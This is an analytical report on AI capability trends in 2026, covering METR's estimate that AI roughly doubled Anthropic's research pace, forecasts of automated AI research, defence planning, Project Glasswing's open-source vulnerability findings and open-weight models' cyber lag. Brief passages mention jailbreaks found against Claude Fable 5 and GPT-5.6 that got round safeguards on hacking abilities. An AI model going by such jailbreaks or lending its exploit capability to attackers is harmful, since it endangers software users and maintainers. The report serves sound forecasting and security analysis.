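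The same distance is therefore a smaller jump when progress is fast. On a trend of 29 points a year, 5.8 points would be only about ten weeks of progress. The size of the jump also depends on which earlier models are used to set the trend. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of the public Epoch Capabilities Index and found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the whole industry. On this reading, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and had now moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes that the conversion is meaningful.

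A measurement artefact is an apparent break that comes from the test. One appeared when METR enlarged its task suite and the estimated doubling time shortened, partly for reasons unrelated to the models. A test can also hide a real break, since two models of very different ability may both score near the maximum on an old benchmark. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so both kinds of error may become more common.

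A result can be exactly on trend and still surprise nearly everyone, because surprise depends on what forecasters expected. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin allowed that people may have been "sleeping on" AI's hacking ability until Mythos drew attention to it. Wiblin added that the right response depends on what the model can do and where the trend is going, and much less on whether the latest model is a big step up from its rivals. That seems right for anyone planning defences, though a forecaster also needs to know whether the earlier trend still predicts progress.

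### Why the first few results are ambiguous

Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year. The table compares the points gained since the break under a six-month jump and under a doubling of the rate.

| Months after the break | Old trend | Six-month jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 24 | 24 | 30 | 48 |

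A model released six months after the break with a score of 12 fits both explanations exactly. A year later, their predictions differ by 12 points, which equals a year of progress at the old rate.

Noise makes it harder to tell a jump from a change in the rate of progress. Suppose developers release a model every two months, and each score typically misses the true trend by two points. A slope fitted to the first three models has a standard error of about 8.5 points a year, so a true slope of 12 could easily come out as 4 or 20. With seven models, covering a full year, the standard error falls to about 2.3, and a slope of 12 is easy to distinguish from one of 24. People also tend to start looking for a break after one high result, which is more likely than most to have benefited from luck.

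In spring 2026, Mythos was the only model clearly above Anthropic's trend. Benjamin Todd listed four possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The result could be a fluke. Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large, which fits this explanation. AI could be learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks keep accelerating. Or AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. A fluke wouldn't change the trend, a one-off increase in compute would produce a jump, and either of the other two would change the rate of progress. Todd found the first two most plausible but couldn't rule out any of the four.

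The results Todd said to watch also included whether METR would measure an 80% time horizon of about six hours for Mythos, as the model's AECI score suggested. METR's estimate was about half that. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old AECI line, within the margin of error. Both results favoured a jump, or something smaller, over a change in the rate of progress. Neither was decisive. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos, so it showed little about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

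### Mythos and the two halves of hacking

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately. An attacker needs both, because a flaw is harmless until someone works out how to use it to make the software do what they want.

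To measure how well models exploit security flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a specialised capabilities index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end for Mythos is a real jump, but the seven-month estimate is rough.

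Some people had compared Mythos with GPT-5.5 and seen no difference. Many of them were using results from an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also already near the maximum, so they couldn't show the gap. It appeared on newer and harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym, in which a model gets a description of a real flaw and has to exploit it to run its own code. The benchmark's makers think only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws can be exploited this way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. The result barely changed with any ceiling above 50%, so this adjustment is unlikely to explain the jump.

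Epoch AI could not do the same calculation for finding flaws, because no benchmark of that skill still had room for improvement, so it counted discoveries instead. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them.

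Some evidence suggests that they would have. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. Curl has few flaws left, so this result may not apply to ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos had probably improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious than at finding flaws. Both improvements save people a lot of work, so the practical effect could be large even if Mythos was hardly better at finding flaws.

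The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws may also have been partly due to faster progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites a UK government estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. A one-off success at Anthropic would not explain that result, although the two companies could each have made a jump by greatly increasing training compute. With so few models, the safest forecast was to start from the higher level and allow for faster growth from there.

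### The faster trend after 2024

The best-established change in the rate of progress began in 2024, when developers started to train models to reason step by step. METR's first report on time horizons suggested that the doubling time had shortened that year from seven months to between three and five, but the estimate was based on six data points.

By April 2026 there was enough data to test properly for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a curve that steepens over time, and checked how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. This evidence came more than a year after a handful of data points had first suggested acceleration.

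Many forecasters still expected the faster trend to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's expanded task suite, predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If total training compute grows fourfold in a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10%, compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold. Once that share reaches 50%, it can at most double, and after that compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

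The reasoning is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's earlier measure was still doubling about every four months. The prediction still has a year left. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or something else may have taken over as its contribution faded, as in Ge and colleagues' account of overlapping S-curves. Forecasters who know why a trend sped up can say when that cause should run out, but they also need to know whether another will replace it.

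The 2024 break bears on a later dispute about whether AI coding tools sped up Anthropic's progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist split the industry's trend by company. The slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own slope did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so the industry's pace had not doubled twice. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit AI coding tools for Anthropic's break, when OpenAI had a similar one before such tools were much use. Anthropic may just have learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

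### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

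METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for this is the AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty from METR's choices about the analysis. Across other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

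According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AECI data show that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at a faster rate than before. The evidence for the faster rate comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, since the public models alone could also fit a single jump with no change in the rate. Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

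A jump combined with a faster rate is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that replots METR's chart, reports that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers raised the figure to 1.69. For a short-horizon forecast, the difference between 1.9 and 1.63 times the old rate hardly matters. Six months at those rates equals 11.4 and 9.8 months of old-rate progress, respectively. Over two years, the difference grows to six and a half months. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the apparent pattern to be noise.

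METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That figure is a judgement and is much less certain than the 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could therefore still be right, even if AI assistance now sustains the pace. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

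Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted report might not have settled the argument.

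METR disclosed two other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR points out that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Its public criticism is therefore some evidence of its independence, though outsiders cannot tell how the prospect of future access affected the rest of the report.

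METR's staff did not find AI systems running the research by themselves. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs that it might soon do so. (In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, it found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.)

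### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may have sped up researchers far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a factor of about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument starts by treating capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *s* the original growth rate of software efficiency, so that capability grew at *c* + *s*. If the total is now *A* times as fast and compute is growing as before, software must be growing at *A*(*c* + *s*) − *c*. Dividing by *s* gives the speed-up in software progress:

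*m* = *A* + (*A* − 1)*c*/*s*

With *A* = 2, software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before if compute used to contribute half as much growth as software, and 3 times as fast if they contributed equally. Cotra gives the same range, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. The calculation relies on METR being right that growth in training compute did not accelerate.

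Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, with equal weight on labour and experiment compute, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress *m* times as fast takes *m*² times as much effective labour. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

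The square comes from assuming that labour and compute matter equally, which no one has measured well. If labour has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same software speed-up needs only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. With a weight of 0.3, it needs 10 to 39 times. Some economists think experiments limit progress so much that no amount of extra labour could double its pace. If METR's result is correct, they are wrong at the current level of acceleration, though they may be right at a higher one.

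Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each further one takes more work. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour to hold the new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10. This adjustment is the loosest part of the calculation. Its direction is plausible, but its size depends on when AI began to matter and how quickly research gets harder, and there is little public evidence from METR on either.

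Squaring turns a modest error in METR's estimate into a large error in the labour figure. The table shows the results of Cotra's first two steps for different estimates of how much AI has accelerated progress overall. The lower number in each range applies if compute contributed half as much growth as software, and the higher number applies if it contributed the same amount.

| Acceleration due to AI | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in labour |
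|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is correct and AI caused 80% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.3. AI would then be making researchers a little over twice as fast, which is impressive but far less than ten times.

Cotra notes that a factor of ten fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the speed-up at a factor of about twelve. The agreement deserves little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. When staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that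 Anthropic would then have to be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

The trend in the self-reports may be more informative than their level. Todd reports that the median answer in February was a factor of two, and the average for Mythos was four. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the sixfold rise from two to twelve in under a year would still be real. But these figures come from different surveys and informal reports, so even the rise is uncertain.

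Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that the code was of similar quality and no wordier, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer. Even if the assumptions hold, "more than double" is only a lower limit, and it is consistent with every row of the table, so it can't show which row is right. The evidence for a large effect on researchers is fairly good, but the estimate of a factor of ten depends mostly on the AECI and the assumed formula.

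### Revised forecasts of automated research

Professional forecasters had not expected this so soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, took METR's figures to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in the project's most aggressive model-based forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

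The project's main forecast is when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which roughly means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that all the project's forecasters now thought it likely to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

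The project first extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, which gave mid-to-late 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI handles gave late 2027, and extending the staff's estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. The project also took its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. It moved later when the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's effect grew more slowly in the futures that met both conditions than in most of those that met only the November one.

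These methods are less independent than they look. Most extrapolate from a year or less of data from Anthropic, and all their forecasts would be too early if 2026 was an unusually good year. Filtering the old model leaves only the futures to which it gave the lowest probability, so the result depends on the model's most extreme settings. The project also couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

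How much to revise a forecast also depends on how often METR would report a doubling when none had occurred. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% prior chance, and METR would detect a real one 80% of the time. After METR reports a speed-up, the chance that it is real rises to 25% if METR would report one by mistake 10% of the time, or to about 63% if it would do so only 2% of the time. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses makes the higher error rate hard to dismiss, though the hidden evidence may have given METR better grounds for confidence.

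Mowshowitz thought that much of the shock was the forecasters' own fault. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, but people had discounted what the companies said about themselves. METR's result was no great surprise to anyone who had believed Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are now overreacting.

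### Evidence that progress has not sped up everywhere

If AI tools were doubling the pace of research, other companies with similar tools should be speeding up too. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

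A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI could have become more useful between the two statements, or he could have meant only that AI contributes a lot, which is compatible with a steady overall rate of progress. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, but it covers an earlier period.

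Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads a November OpenAI report as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI should be seeing a much clearer effect if AI were doubling the pace of research. The levelling off is weaker evidence than it seems, because computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, and AI could still help them choose better ones. But it does suggest that extra labour is running into the limit sceptics predicted.

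*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people often draw together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, which Davidson thinks METR's report strongly supports. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That would require better models to add a lot of research labour, the labour to speed up research despite limited compute, and the research to produce still better models. METR's report is good evidence for the first of these steps but weaker evidence for the second, because a compute shortage that does not prevent one doubling could still prevent the next.

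In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. His median date for broad automation is more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's, but the next year of measurements may not settle the disagreement. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new, faster rate, Erdil can still expect compute to become the bottleneck later, and the AI Futures Project can still expect automation to overcome it. Erdil would find it much harder to explain a further rise in the rate if compute grew only as fast as before.

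## Lead time for building defences

Anyone who needs months to build a defence has to start before it is clear whether the faster progress of 2026 will last. Their lead time is the time between a usable warning and the moment a capability reaches people who could do harm with it. Their preparation time is how long they need to build the defence and put it into use. If preparation time is longer than lead time, attackers will have the capability before defenders are ready.

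Lead time and preparation time are both uncertain. Lead time can continue after a company first builds a model with the capability, because the company may restrict access to it. It ends when someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards, or when another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker controls. Preparation depends on hiring, testing and persuading other people to act, and often takes longer than planned.

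Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 16 months, and preparation is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12. If the two are independent, the defence has a one in three chance of being late, even though the median lead time is two months longer than the median preparation time. Preparation takes longer than the lead time in three of the nine equally likely combinations (4 and 6, 4 and 12, 8 and 12). The risk is lower if the faster AI progress that shortens lead times also gives defenders better tools, and higher if it overloads the same few engineers with urgent work.

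A median arrival date is a poor deadline because a planner who times a defence to be ready on that date has a 50% chance of being late, even if the work finishes on schedule. Planners need the probability that the capability will arrive before the defence can be ready.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to act on a probability. Suppose a council can grit its roads tonight at a cost *C*. If it doesn't and the roads freeze, it will suffer a loss *L* that gritting would have avoided. Gritting costs *C* whatever the weather, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, where *p* is the probability of ice. The council should therefore grit the roads when

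*p* > *C*/*L*

A defence against a dangerous AI capability might take six months to build, cost 10 and avoid a loss of 100. The planner should start now if the chance that the capability will reach attackers within six months is above 10/100, or 10%. If that chance is 25%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 25, which is more than the defence costs. The median arrival date may still be far away, and if the risk is the same every month, it is a little over 14 months ahead.

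This calculation assumes that an early start still saves the full 100 if the capability arrives in month three. That may be roughly true of work that is useful before it is finished, such as fixing the most exposed systems first. A defence that is useless until finished can't help in the first six months. Starting it now instead of six months from now protects against an arrival in the second six months, which has about a 19% probability at the same monthly risk. The expected saving is then 19, and the extra cost is at most 10 because a planner who waits may have to pay for the defence anyway. Starting now is still right, but some of the money should probably go on quicker measures for the first six months.

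The forecast doesn't have to be very precise. Forecasts of 25% and 60% differ greatly, but both are above the 10% threshold, so they lead to the same decision. A disagreement between 5% and 15% would matter more, because the threshold lies between them. Changes in the costs and losses can matter just as much, as the table shows with the chance of arrival held at 25%.

| Situation | Cost | Avoidable loss | Threshold | Decision at 25% |
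|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 100 | 10% | Start |
| The defence prevents only half the harm | 10 | 50 | 20% | Start |
| Only 30% of organisations still act on warnings | 10 | 30 | 33% | Wait |
| Ordinary security needs already justify half the cost | 5 | 100 | 5% | Start |
| A company pays the full cost but would bear a fifth of the loss | 10 | 20 | 50% | Wait |

A planner who follows the rule will raise many false alarms. If each warning has a 25% chance of coming true, three in four preparations will prove unnecessary, though still worth paying for. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 25% every time has a 10% chance of raising eight false alarms in a row. After repeated false alarms, people may stop responding. Once only 30% of organisations act on a warning, the same spending avoids much less harm, so a planner should take into account that a false alarm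 today can weaken the response to future warnings.

Partial defences can be better value than complete ones. A measure that costs 2 and avoids a loss of 40 has a threshold of 5%, so it is worth starting on weaker evidence than the full programme needs. In the last row of the table, the company would need a 50% chance before acting, although society as a whole should act at 10%. This gap is a reason for governments to share the cost. If a government paid 8 of the 10, the company's threshold would also be 10%.

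### Project Glasswing and government limits

Project Glasswing was an attempt to create lead time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and asked them to use it to secure important software. Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Anthropic's prediction that many AI companies would soon have equally capable models. Anthropic also admitted that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

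Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model with similar capabilities, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It now relied on safeguards instead of restricted access to keep attackers from using the model's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting round those safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep the model from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone to comply, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts.

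The government also asked OpenAI to delay its next release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and *AISN #77* reports that it launched publicly on 9 July. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found jailbreaks within hours that worked across the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI says it fixed them.

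Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Delays that long can be enough to repair a model's safeguards, which one developer controls and can update in one place. Repairing the software that attackers might target takes much longer, because it belongs to thousands of organisations and many volunteer projects. An executive order from early June asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. That allows time for testing, but not for the repairs that Glasswing was meant to produce.

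### The pace of repairs

Outsiders can measure only part of what Glasswing achieved. Anthropic publishes a record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each project's maintainers have to check the reports and write fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and again in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines his counts with figures from Anthropic's dashboard.

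| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's record | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

The two counts of fixes lead to very different conclusions. VulnCheck uses the lower one, 15 flaws fixed in eight weeks, and at that rate maintainers would need about half a century to fix the rest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on a German AI site, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that the higher count includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The higher count is therefore the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

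Repairs are falling behind even by the higher count, which rose by 208 in about eight weeks, or roughly 26 a week. By the dashboard's count, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November, so about 4,460 still had no published fix. At 26 a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Most of the delay comes from people having to check the findings. Anthropic said in October that its open-source scanning had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws and that it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moved some of the checking to the people who had to write the fixes. The maintainer of curl, the data-transfer program in which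 Mythos had earlier found one minor flaw, assessed 25 of a later batch of 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

The backlog overstates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence that the losses avoided were smaller than the launch announcement implied, though it is of little use for judging the flaws that Anthropic has not yet disclosed.

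Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own project verifies every AI-found flaw and sends maintainers a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, and Cornelißen has an interest in the method looking good. But if checking delays repairs, funding reviewers could protect more software than restricting access for a few extra weeks.

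Large companies seem to have made better use of the time. In a May update, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic's public record doesn't include flaws that partners find and fix in their own products, so the open-source figures understate Glasswing's effectiveness.

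AI can both find and fix software flaws, but its fixes are not yet reliable enough to go without human review. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few repairs met that standard. Many blocked some ways of exploiting the flaw but left others open, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Stronger models have since appeared, and six difficult flaws may not be typical, but planners shouldn't assume that repair will speed up as much as discovery has.

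A published fix protects only the people who have installed it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in the magazine that Poireault writes for. That month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser before users received the update. Once developers publish a fix, the lead time for everyone who hasn't installed it may be very short.

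### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban anyone or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough upper limit on how long restricted access can keep a capability from attackers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks testing particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it.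 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, using GLM-5.3.

AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. Cost will not deter attackers much. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

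Counting from 7 April, a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce that jump. If open models follow the old trend at the usual lag, they will match Mythos about seven months later, between March and June 2027. Defenders therefore had between 4 and 14 months from the announcement. Even 14 months is far less than the three years or more it would take to clear the open-source backlog at its recent pace.

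In the tests, the best open-weight model of June was level with closed models from before Mythos. It was therefore premature for Uren (2026) to argue in a newsletter that month that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting access to Mythos moot. But the defenders' advantage was only months long, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare now because "The timeline is not years, it is months."

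### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 most people had about a day to prepare after a warning about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. PHP's security team was keeping the flaws secret until fixes were ready, but on 20 October someone revealed their existence and reference numbers in a post on the forum Hacker News (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). European and British cybersecurity agencies told organisations to get ready to install the fixes immediately. The European agency added that those that couldn't should consider disconnecting exposed systems.

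The warning came early but was hard to act on. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed to act. One setting was widely shared as the remedy, while nobody mentioned the stopgap that worked. The security team brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. With an up-to-date list of their software, they would have known in advance whether they ran PHP. Keeping such a list is a partial defence that takes little effort and also helps with future flaws.

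Secrecy had not kept the flaws from attackers either. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, so the first people to face attacks had no public warning. Yet Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a few maintainers had known about one bug for two years. Knowing that a bug exists gives people no reason to hurry until they also know that an attacker can use it.

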